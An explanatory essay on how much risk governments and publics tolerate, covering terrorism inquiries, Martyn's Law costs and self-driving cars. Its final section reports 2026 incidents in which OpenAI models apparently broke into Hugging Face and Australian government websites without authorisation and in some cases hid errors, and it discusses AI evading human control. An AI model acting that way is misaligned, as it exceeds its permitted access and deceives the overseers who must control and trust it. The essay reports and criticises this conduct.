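On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport and tried to kill eight other children and two adults. The police did not declare the attack terrorism because they could not establish that he had an ideological aim. People had referred him to Prevent three times since 2019, and officials had closed the case each time. Meanwhile he bought machetes and the ingredients for ricin, a poison, online, according to V2 Radio's *Axel Rudakubana's parents could have prevented Southport attack, inquiry finds*.

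Sir Adrian Fulford, the retired judge who chaired the Southport Inquiry, asked whether the danger was apparent beforehand and how well each organisation had managed it. He concluded in 2026 that the attack could and should have been prevented. IBTimes UK's *Southport Inquiry Finds the Murders of Three Girls 'Foreseeable and Avoidable'* quotes him as writing that it was no "bolt of lightning out of a clear blue sky".

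Fulford could be more definite than Saunders because fewer things had to go right to prevent the attack. In 2022 the attacker was caught with a knife on a bus. Fulford found that if the police had taken his history into account, they would have arrested him and discovered an al-Qaeda manual and the seeds used to make ricin.

The inquiry also found that no organisation had taken responsibility for the risk, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Southport Inquiry’s first Report published*. Police, social workers, mental health staff and Prevent officials each dealt with part of the problem and shared too little information. Fulford also blamed the parents. It is hard to say that the government had accepted the remaining risk, since nobody had weighed it as a whole and decided to leave it. An earlier official review had found that Prevent officials put too much weight on the boy's lack of a clear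 ideology, so he fell outside a programme designed for terrorists even though he was plainly dangerous.

Mahmood, the Home Secretary, told MPs that the inquiry had exposed "a series of tragic failures", and she promised a full response that summer. Counter Terrorism Policing said it would respond jointly with the Home Office to the recommendations on Prevent. Fulford's inquiry then moved to a second phase.

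### Christchurch

New Zealand's Royal Commission examined what public agencies had known about the man who murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques on 15 March 2019, and whether they could have stopped him. Its report, published in December 2020, found that they could have detected his preparations only by chance. He had acted alone, and no agency had information that should have alerted it until he emailed his manifesto to politicians and others minutes before he began shooting.

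The commissioners still found serious faults. The intelligence agencies had concentrated too heavily on Islamist extremism, without a properly informed decision to do so. But the commissioners concluded that a better balance would not have revealed the attacker. The police had also failed to follow proper standards when they gave him a firearms licence. One of his referees was a friend who knew him largely through online gaming.

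Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern apologised for the failings, and her government accepted all 44 recommendations in principle. Some Muslim organisations had been telling officials for years about threats against their communities, and they were disappointed that the commissioners did not hold the agencies more responsible.

| Inquiry | Main question | Could the attack have been stopped? |
|---|---|---|
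| Intelligence and Security Committee, 2006 and 2009 | Were MI5's decisions reasonable at the time? | It did not criticise the decisions |
| London inquests, 2011 | Did any failing contribute to the deaths? | The evidence did not show this |
| Anderson, 2017 | Were the internal reviews sound? | Conceivably, in Manchester |
| Christchurch, 2020 | Could agencies have known and acted? | Only by chance |
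| Saunders, 2023 | Did something go wrong, and did it matter? | Possibly |
| Fulford, 2026 | Was the danger apparent, and who managed it? | Yes, and it should have been |

British inquiries have reached harsher verdicts over time, but they asked different questions, the later ones had better access to evidence, and the Southport attacker had given far more warning than the London bombers. The harsher verdicts therefore may not mean that the country now tolerates less risk.

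### Judging with hindsight

People who investigate an attack know that it happened, and this can make it seem easier to predict than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Those told instead that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who did not know the result.

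Hindsight can also affect decisions about blame. In 1995 the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent thought it should. A second group read that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of them found the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made little difference.

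A related error, outcome bias, is to judge a decision by its result even when the risks were known all along. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. Students thought better of the decision if the patient lived than if he died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both cases. Students who were asked said that the outcome should not affect their judgment.

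When Abedi attacked, MI5 had more than 20,000 closed subjects of interest, and he was one of two who carried out attacks that spring. His file looks damning when read alone, because it included contacts with several extremists, visits to Libya and the two pieces of intelligence, and the automated search had flagged it. But even a test that flagged both men and wrongly flagged only one in a hundred of the others would have produced about 200 false alarms, so 99 per cent of the people it flagged would have been harmless. By November 2021 there were more than 40,000 closed subjects, so the same test would have produced about twice as many false alarms.

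The importance of the flag on Abedi depends on how many other people the search flagged. Anderson wrote that Abedi was one of "a small number", but Saunders wrote that the search had flagged "a significant number" of others. Neither gave a figure, so the public cannot tell whether officers had ten files to look at or several hundred.

Inquiries also mostly study attacks that succeeded. Active subjects of interest were behind the great majority of the 20 Islamist plots that MI5 and the police had stopped since 2013, so Anderson warned against concluding from the 2017 attacks alone that MI5 was watching the wrong people. Moving officers from active cases to closed ones might have allowed some of those plots to succeed.

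Saunders worried that his own findings could have a similar effect. If officers feared criticism for any lead they set aside, they might assume the worst about every lead and have too little time for the most serious ones. He said that he did not want this.

Saunders's method reduced the problem of hindsight but could not remove it, because officers were recalling what they had thought more than four years earlier. In another 1975 study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found that people misremember their own predictions as closer to what happened. Witness C may have done the same, but the evidence is more credible because an officer in that position had an obvious reason to deny having seen any danger. Saunders also relied on the conduct of the other two officers, who acted promptly once they received Witness C's report. This suggests that an earlier report would have prompted earlier action.

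### Mistakes that residual risk can hide

The number of closed files is a good reason not to blame MI5 for failing to watch Abedi constantly, but a much weaker excuse for the late report. By then Witness C had one piece of intelligence to deal with, rather than 20,000 people to choose among, and already thought it might be urgent. Reporting it the same day would have taken very little effort, so the delay would probably fail the ALARP test that HSE applies to industry. Cropping a photograph properly would also have taken little effort.

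If the public had simply accepted in 2017 that some attackers get through, it would probably never have learned about the late report. MI5's internal review did not reveal it, and neither did Anderson, who had a pass to MI5's headquarters and read drafts for months. MI5 told him that its officers had not connected the intelligence with terrorism, and he repeated this in good faith. Saunders discovered otherwise only by hearing from the officers. He wrote that MI5's official position was sometimes a "retrospective justification" for what its officers had or had not done.

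Finding a mistake does not show that correcting it will save many lives. The next attacker may benefit from a different mistake, or from none, as in Christchurch. But a government can reasonably ask people to tolerate the remaining risk only if somebody can check that its security service is doing its job.

### The duty of candour

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would require British officials to tell the truth about public tragedies, even when doing so damages their reputation. It is usually called the Hillsborough Law, after the football stadium in Sheffield where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The police covered up their mistakes and blamed the crowd.

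The government introduced the bill in September 2025, but a dispute about the intelligence services delayed it. Ministers initially wanted the heads of the agencies to control what their officers could disclose to an inquiry. Families of those killed in Manchester objected that this would let the heads hide their agencies' failures. After pressure from bereaved families, the government agreed that the duty would cover the intelligence services, with a "secure process" for information that could affect national security (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). MPs passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026.

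Lawless expected the House of Lords to approve the Hillsborough Law within weeks, but it was still a bill at the end of October, when PoliticsHome published the opinion article *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026).

MI5's recent record in court has strengthened the families' case. In July 2026 a watchdog reported that the agency had misled courts about a neo-Nazi informant (ABC News, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026). In November the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its staff over false evidence would not be in the public interest. McCallum apologised again for "serious failures" (Reuters, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026). The court said that the police could still pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors.

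The agencies have good reasons for some secrecy. As Anderson pointed out, revealing the source of intelligence can endanger an informant's life or make a technique useless. Saunders accepted this and kept part of his report secret, but he made MI5 justify each request for secrecy. His experience suggests that the secure process should let an inquiry question junior officers directly, because a senior official could sincerely give it the same inaccurate account that Anderson received in 2017.

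## Why do governments add measures after attacks they said would happen?

Ministers usually respond to a terrorist attack with new measures even when their government had forecast attacks, as they did in Britain after Heaton Park and in Australia after Bondi. Britain suffered nearly two attacks a year in the run-up to the 2023 edition of CONTEST, so officials learn little about the overall threat from one more. An insurer is in a similar position when it expects some houses to burn down every year, but it does not rewrite its policies after each fire.

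Some of this may be grief or panic, but researchers have also found reasons why a calm and calculating government would do it.

### Measures that voters can see

In *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2007) built a mathematical model of the interaction between a government, its voters and a terrorist group. The government can spend money on visible measures that each protect against one kind of attack, such as airport scanners to stop hijackers. It can also pay for hidden work, such as running informants, which helps against every kind of attack. The government and the voters want somewhat different things. For instance, ministers might prefer to spend some of the money on a project of their own.

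Terrorists respond to defences by switching to attacks that have become relatively easy. Voters decide whether to keep the government, but can judge it only on what they see.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that £50 million would buy either scanners for every airport or enough informants to stop 30 per cent of all plots. The scanners would stop only 10 per cent, because most hijackers would attack railway stations instead. But voters cannot tell a minister who hired informants from one who spent the money on a pet project. Voters who want the money spent on security can reward only a minister who buys scanners, so a minister who wants to be re-elected buys them. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that electoral pressure makes governments spend more on visible measures than would best protect the public, even though everyone in the model acts rationally.

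The problem would disappear if ministers and voters wanted the same things, because voters could then leave the choice to ministers. It would also be smaller if terrorists could not switch targets. Some attackers are fixated on one target, and a barrier in front of it may then be as effective as it looks. Voters could also reward hidden work if they could see it, which is perhaps one reason why the heads of MI5 publish the number of plots stopped. The number of attacks is a less useful measure of a government's performance, because a badly protected country can easily go several years without a serious attack.

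Voters may value feeling safe as well as being safe. If so, a visible guard at the door can reassure them in a way that an unseen informant cannot, and some of the apparent overspending is not wasted.

British budgets only partly fit the model. The recent increase for the intelligence services was about four times the increase for counter-terrorism policing, and hardly anyone sees what the intelligence services do with the money. But ministers announced the sum in Parliament, so the increase itself was visible to voters.

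### Preventing terrorism or preventing blame

Voters also have views about which attacks a government should have stopped. In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) first asked 60 students how the US Department of Homeland Security should set its priorities. More than half wanted it to balance how likely an attack was against how much harm it would do. Almost nobody wanted it to focus on the attacks people would blame it for.

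The researchers then asked 111 other students how much they would blame the government, on a scale from 0 to 6, if terrorists struck landmarks such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The students gave an average of 3.5 for an attack with a hijacked plane and 2.9 for one with a truck bomb. Later, in what seemed to be a separate study, they rated the truck bomb attack as more likely. Whether students were told that 50 or 300 people would die made no difference to how much they blamed the government.

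Experts' budget priorities were also more closely correlated with blame than with likelihood. About 300 members of the Decision Analysis Society, who weigh probabilities professionally, considered 14 possible attacks. Half rated how much they would blame the government for each attack, and half rated how likely each was. Everyone then rated how much priority each attack should have in the budget. The average correlation with priority was 0.63 for blame and only 0.23 for likelihood, even though the second group had just rated the likelihoods. Among analysts with doctorates and at least ten years' experience, the figures were 0.73 and 0.20.

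In the last experiment, 180 adults rated twelve attacks, and half of them also saw a ranking by likelihood that supposedly came from experts. Seeing the ranking raised the correlation between an attack's likelihood and its budget priority from almost zero to 0.67, but blame was unrelated to likelihood in either group.

An official can therefore persuade people in advance to guard against the most likely attacks, but they will still blame her if an unlikely one succeeds. If she cares most about her reputation, she will guard against the attacks that would upset people most. This would help explain why the United States kept paying for air marshals.

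The evidence is only suggestive. McGraw and colleagues surveyed no policy makers, and all the attacks were imaginary. The last experiment had only about 18 people in each group, and the change in budget priorities was barely statistically significant. It is also not obvious that people should blame the government more for likelier attacks. Someone might reasonably blame it more for a hijacking because it has spent billions on controlling airports. The researchers found no sign that people blamed the government more for attacks that seemed easier to prevent, but the twelve attacks seemed about equally easy to prevent, so this check could not show much.

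McGraw and colleagues suggest appointing homeland security officials for life or for fixed terms, like judges, so that they could ignore public anger. The unelected head of MI5 is already in something like this position when he moves staff from work on terrorism to work on Russian sabotage, but ministers, who propose new laws, are not.

### Rewards for relief

Elections may also discourage governments from preparing for disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for sending relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although each $1 spent on preparation reduced later damage by about $15. *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* (Malhotra, 2012), a summary of the research, estimated that doubling relief payments gained the party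 about half a percentage point of the vote.

Governments' rush to add protection against terrorism is consistent with this finding, because it usually comes just after an attack, when voters are paying attention. Few ministers would have gained much by making concert halls write lockdown plans in 2016. The rest of the finding probably applies less well to terrorism than the timing does. Hurricane relief gives many voters money, whereas even a terrible attack leaves only a few hundred people in need of help. The $15 figure is also no guide to the value of counter-terrorism measures, because attackers, unlike hurricanes, can look for the places with the weakest defences.

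### Martyn's Law

Martyn Hett was one of the 22 people murdered at the Manchester Arena in May 2017. *What Martyn's Law means for charities* (Gibb, 2026) reports that his mother, Figen Murray, campaigned for a law that would make venues prepare for terrorism. Before that law, venues had only official advice, which they could ignore. A 2019 survey of 550 organisations for the government found that managers tended to give counter-terrorism lower priority than legal requirements. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and the London Bridge coroner had asked ministers to consider clarifying venues' legal duties, and Saunders, in the first volume of his Manchester inquiry, told ministers to create a legal duty.

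The result was the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025. It has two tiers, which depend on how many people a venue can reasonably expect at one time:

- **Standard duty (200 to 799 people):** the operator must have procedures for an attack, such as getting people out or locking the doors. The law firm Travers Smith notes that these venues do not have to install any physical protection.
- **Enhanced duty (800 or more):** the operator must also take measures to make the venue less vulnerable and reduce the harm from an attack, and send the regulator a document explaining them.

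Both duties apply only "so far as reasonably practicable", as in the ALARP test. Fines can reach £10,000 for a standard venue and, for an enhanced venue, £18 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger.

The government originally planned to set the lower threshold at 100 people. In its early 2024 consultation, only 39 per cent of respondents from venues for 100 to 299 people thought standard-tier venues should have a legal duty. Among places of worship, 30 per cent thought so, and 64 per cent worried about whether they could afford to keep operating. Ministers then doubled the threshold. The Home Office's impact assessment, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024), estimates that the law covers 178,900 of about 928,000 public premises, so about four in five have no duty under it. A dance class like the one in Southport would almost certainly be among them. Places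 of worship stay in the standard tier however large they are, although terrorists have recently attacked synagogues.

Parliament responded to a massacre by requiring more protection and, in the same Act, limiting how much anyone has to provide. It based the limit on what small venues could manage, which is easier to defend in public than a limit based on an acceptable number of deaths.

### What Martyn's Law would have to achieve

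The Home Office expects the law to cost £1.83 billion over ten years, or about £3,300 for each standard venue and £52,000 for each enhanced one. Organisations that run venues will pay nearly all of this, and the regulator will cost only about £47 million. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a government buys visible measures with money it could have spent on hidden ones. Because venues bear most of the cost of this visible measure, it is more tempting to ministers but takes very little money from MI5.

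Officials put a money value on only one benefit, a fall in ordinary crime worth about £20 million. They say nobody can predict future attacks or how the law would change them. But they estimate that each death from terrorism costs at least £3 million, which is enough for a rough break-even calculation.

| Home Office estimate | Cost over ten years, less the fall in crime | Deaths the law must prevent each year to break even |
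|---|---|---|
| Low | £0.55 billion | about 18 |
| Central | £1.81 billion | about 60 |
| High | £4.94 billion | about 160 |

Terrorists killed 99 people in the UK between 2005 and July 2023, about five a year. Even if the law prevented every such death and cost only the Home Office's lowest estimate, the monetary value of preventing those deaths would be less than the law's cost.

The case for the law is stronger when wider losses are included. The attacks of 2017 may have cost up to £3.6 billion, most of it in lost output, so the law would break even if it prevented half the damage of one such year each decade. It would have applied at two of the five places attacked that year, the Manchester Arena and the area around London Bridge, where 30 of the 36 victims died. However, much of what the law requires is planning how to respond once an attack has begun. A trained steward with a first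 aid kit may keep somebody from bleeding to death, but will do much less to reduce the lost output, which comes largely from people hearing about the attack.

The Home Office still concludes that the law is value for money, because doing nothing would meet none of the government's four objectives. But only one of those objectives is to reduce the impact of attacks. The others are clearer responsibility, more consistent security and more support for venues. A new law was likely to do better on these than no law, so the same argument would justify almost any version of the law at almost any price.

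The government has understated what the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 will cost small organisations. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson told peers in April 2026 that a small organisation would pay about £330 over ten years (Parallel Parliament, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 Debate*, 2026). His department's central estimate is ten times that, so he may have mistaken the yearly figure for the total. Most of the cost is staff time, which a village hall run by volunteers may not notice as spending.

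None of this has taken effect yet. The Act became law on 3 April 2025, with a preparation period of at least two years (Elder, 2026, *Martyn's Law*). Gibb, who runs the scheme at the regulator, the Security Industry Authority, wrote in November 2026 that it would start in spring 2027 at the earliest. The day before, the Department for Education had given schools and nurseries in England guidance on preparing for it (*The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025*, 2026). Almost ten years will have passed since the bombing by the time venues have to comply, so ministers did not rush the law through in a panic.

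### Are measures ever withdrawn?

Governments sometimes remove measures, though usually slowly. Threat levels are the easiest to lower. JTAC, the team of analysts that sets the British level, lowered it from "severe" to "substantial" in February 2022, three months after raising it because of a bomb outside a Liverpool hospital. But the change did not remove any barriers or repeal any laws, and ministers did not have to make the decision.

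Emergency powers tend to end when a court rules against them or a deadline arrives. After the London bombings of 2005, Parliament let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days without charge, but it had to renew the power regularly. The government let the power lapse in January 2011, and the limit returned to 14 days. In 2010 Theresa May, then home secretary, suspended a power to stop and search people without suspicion after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it. France ended its state of emergency in November 2017 after almost two years, but first wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. It sent soldiers to patrol the streets in January 2015, and soldiers were still patrolling when the British Home Office looked into the matter nine years later.

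Airport rules can last even longer. American passengers had to take off their shoes from 2006 until July 2025 because a man had tried to blow up a plane with a shoe bomb in 2001. Britain restricted liquids in hand luggage in 2006 after police uncovered a plot to bomb airliners. Edinburgh and Birmingham airports lifted the 100-millilitre limit in 2025, once they had better scanners. In 2013 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) announced it would allow small knives on planes, but dropped the plan when flight attendants and members of Congress objected. Yet it had allowed short scissors back on board in December 2005 even though most Americans opposed the change, and the public got used to it.

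An official who removes a security measure takes a personal risk, because she can easily be blamed if an attack follows. If she keeps it, millions of passengers each lose a few minutes. An expiry date changes this, because someone then has to argue for keeping the measure. New technology also makes removal easier, because the official can say that passengers are losing no protection.

Martyn's Law has no expiry date, but a review is due by April 2030. If the law starts in spring 2027, the reviewers will have about three years of evidence. At recent rates, terrorists would kill perhaps ten people in that time, many of them in places the law does not cover. The reviewers can count the venues with written plans, but they are unlikely to learn whether the plans save lives.

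### When adding a measure makes sense

Some new measures are good ideas that nobody had acted on. The 2017 attack at Westminster showed how easily a driver could kill people near Parliament. When another man drove at people there in August 2018, the barriers stopped his car and, in the Home Office's view, prevented further harm. Governments can learn from an attack even when they expected attacks in general, because it may reveal a method or a weakness that officials had underestimated. Officials learned less about methods from the Manchester attack, since gunmen had already killed 90 people at the Bataclan concert hall in Paris in 2015, but it did show how little the voluntary advice to venues was achieving.

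New protection can also help people live with the risk that remains. The Home Office says that visible security reassures the public, and cites good customer feedback. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from organisations that had chosen to install the security. Guards at the door may also remind other people of a danger they had forgotten. But reassurance is not the only reason to add measures. A government that changed nothing after 22 people died at a concert would be treating terrorism as an acceptable risk, like lightning, rather than a tolerable one, and most people have never agreed to that.

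This defence applies only to measures whose benefits justify their cost. In response to the September 2001 attacks, the United States fitted stronger cockpit doors and hired many more air marshals. Both measures probably reassured passengers, but by Stewart and Mueller's figures only the doors were worth the money.

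## How much harm from AI do publics, laws and officials accept now?

No major government seems to have said how much harm from rogue AI it would tolerate. Few people had reason to ask before July 2026, when OpenAI models left a test and attacked another company. The incidents that came to light that year did little damage, but politicians called them unacceptable.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software weaknesses. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Booth thought the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited, and pointed out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

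Some experts disliked the word "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said the system had done what it was asked and had cheated to do it. That is a fair point about motive, but OpenAI had not authorised an attack on anyone, so the episode still counts as rogue AI in the wide sense, which depends on control, not malice.

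In an earlier incident that became public later, OpenAI's models entered Australian government websites without permission during internal training and evaluation in June. The sites included a portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of this only in September. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the files held aggregated statistics, that no individual's medical data had been accessed and that the impact was "relatively minor". He also called OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Albanese, the prime minister, called the incident "obviously unacceptable", according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

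Marles's two statements are compatible. He wanted the public to know that the damage was slight, but he also wanted OpenAI to know that this was no excuse. Under HSE's scheme, too, a small risk can be intolerable if the people in charge manage it badly.

The Australian government set up a taskforce to find out whether anyone had broken the law and whether the law needed changing. OpenAI apologised and promised money for Australia's cyber defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers.

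OpenAI's models had also tried to break into a website of the US Department of Education, and in September the company disclosed six further incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour, some of which involved models hiding errors (The Irish Times, *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that more disclosures were coming but that he knew of nothing else as severe. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the incidents "a sign of things to come". He also argued that many companies would not have reported the milder ones. If he is right, the public record understates how often such incidents happen, and a company that reports more will look worse than one that keeps quiet.

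### What the MPs wanted to know

The British government began looking into the Hugging Face breach within a day of OpenAI's announcement. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting rules applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

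Another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, invited the companies to appear. Its notice, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), listed the planned questions, including whether firms would accept a duty to report evidence that human control may be failing. The committee published the invitations the day before Albanese revealed the Australian breach, when the Hugging Face attack was the main known incident. By the hearing on 13 October, the MPs also knew about the Australian breach.

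OpenAI made its "I cannot assure the committee" remark at this hearing, where it also told MPs that more incidents might come to light, as Constantin reported. So the remark was partly an admission that OpenAI might not yet know everything its models had done, and it did not address how much harm would be tolerable.

A former OpenAI researcher told the same committee that AI companies were taking "catastrophically high" risks. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the researcher mentioned an Anthropic employee who saw a 5 per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. The figure is second-hand and covers no stated period. But if such a plot had even a 1 in 500 chance of killing everyone, each person's risk of dying from it would be 1 in 10,000, which is the most HSE allows an industry to impose on the public in a year.

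The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained the next day that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act.

### What British officials say aloud

McCallum, the head of MI5, had raised the subject a year earlier, in an October 2025 speech reprinted by the Hull & Humber Chamber. He said MI5 also needed to start thinking about autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control". He said it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, even though it might never "mean" any, but that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. He did not estimate how likely such harm was.

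By October 2026 MI5 chief McCallum was more direct. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), his speech presented AI as a risk in itself, as well as a tool for terrorists and hostile states. He said that people had never before faced "an actor which is smarter than we are". He announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which brings in cybersecurity and organised-crime specialists and experts from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. He wants the centre to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give ministers one agreed assessment.

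The new centre could eventually do for AI roughly what JTAC does for terrorism. But it has a few months of incidents to learn from, most of them disclosed voluntarily by a single company, whereas JTAC can draw on decades of plots and attacks.

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said on 30 November that his core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Taken literally, that principle tolerates no failure, but the first two of the four guardrails he wants other countries to agree on imply that AI will sometimes go wrong. The first is that people can tell when this is happening and step in, and the second asks developers to report incidents quickly.

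Burnham also quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the exchange, in which Burnham said he did not want to alarm anybody. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

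In little more than a year, British officials have gone from calling rogue AI a possibility to calling it a serious danger. Their stated aim is to prevent it, and none of them has offered a more limited aim or a numerical target.

### Worry and limits

Polls show that most Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative views than positive ones in each. It also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

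None of these answers shows the most harm a person would accept. Someone may think AI is developing too fast because she fears for her job. Someone who is very concerned about human survival might accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, or might want nobody to build the technology at all.

People's behaviour, by contrast, suggests that they accept the risks of AI, but it is also hard to interpret. Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and many of them must also be worried about AI. People can avoid the risk of a plane crash by giving up flying, but if they gave up ChatGPT they would lose a useful tool and still face the same risk from rogue AI, so continuing to use it is only weak evidence of consent.

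A few surveys have come closer to asking for a limit. The Survey Assessing Risks from AI, by researchers at the University of Queensland, asks Australians how safe AI should be, and they have typically said about as safe as commercial aviation. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and few people would object to the word "safe", so the exact share may not mean much.

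Aviation is a demanding standard, but it still allows some deaths. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that between 2018 and 2022 about one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide. The equivalent for AI is hard to define. A rate per conversation would miss most of what worries people, because a rogue system could harm those who have never used one. A yearly risk for each member of the public would make more sense, but no one can measure it the way Barnett measured deaths on planes. The Australian answers are probably better evidence of the kind of regulation people expect, with strict testing and independent investigation of accidents, than of a specific level of risk they would accept.

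### Self-driving cars

Researchers have found much more precise limits for self-driving cars, perhaps because everyone knows roughly what a car crash is. In one of the best-known studies, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu showed 499 people in China different rates of road deaths and asked whether they would accept each rate. Some read that human drivers caused the deaths, and others read that self-driving cars did.

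The researchers compared the rates at which equal shares of each group said yes. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Their risk had to be about a hundredth of the current risk on the roads for half of the respondents to find it broadly acceptable.

About 1,600 people die on Great Britain's roads each year. If every vehicle drove itself, the first standard would allow 320 to 400 deaths a year, and the second would allow 16. People who answer such questions will therefore state a level of deaths from machines that they would accept, and for many of them it is well above zero.

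People accept less risk from self-driving cars than from human drivers partly because they think highly of their own driving. Three studies of more than 4,500 people, published in 2021 by Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, found that most consider themselves better than the average driver. A car that is safer than average can therefore still seem to them less safe than driving themselves. People also held an algorithm to a higher standard than a human doing the same task, and the researchers found both tendencies hard to change.

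Strict safety standards can lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated in 2017 that allowing self-driving cars onto American roads once they were slightly safer than human drivers would save far more people over the following decades than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Their argument depends on the cars replacing worse drivers and improving with use. It would not apply to an AI system whose failures could be catastrophic, because any lessons from a catastrophe would come too late.

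Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Such drivers still kill people occasionally, so the Act openly allows for some deaths, although ministers didn't have to say how many and could present the policy as a way to save lives.

### What happened when people died

In October 2025 an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, whether society would accept a death caused by a robot. "I think that society will," she replied. She added that society should hold companies to a high standard, and that Waymo expected such things to happen and planned for them.

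Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. By that measure they were nearly seven times as safe, which is better than Liu and colleagues' tolerable standard. The distance was too short to conclude much about deaths, since American drivers would cause fewer than one on average over that many miles.

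Public reaction to earlier cases was mixed. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car, with a safety driver on board, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped testing, and the state's governor suspended its permission to test there. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after Uber had sold its self-driving business. Other companies carried on, and Waymo opened a paid ride service in the same metropolitan area nine months after the death.

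Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost more over a crash that killed nobody. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within the month, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024.

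Tesla has not had to withdraw its driver-assistance system, which requires a human to pay attention, even though the system has been involved in several deaths. But in August 2025 a Florida jury found the company one-third responsible for a woman's death in 2019 and ordered it to pay about $243 million. In October 2025, within days of Mawakana's interview, a Waymo car killed a well-known shop cat in San Francisco. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city politician called for local people to vote on whether to allow robotaxis.

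Mawakana was probably right that people will let robotaxis keep operating after a death, since they did so in 2018. They have been much harder on individual companies, most of all on one that hid the facts. The Australian government was also angrier about OpenAI's delay than about the lost statistics.

### What the laws count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

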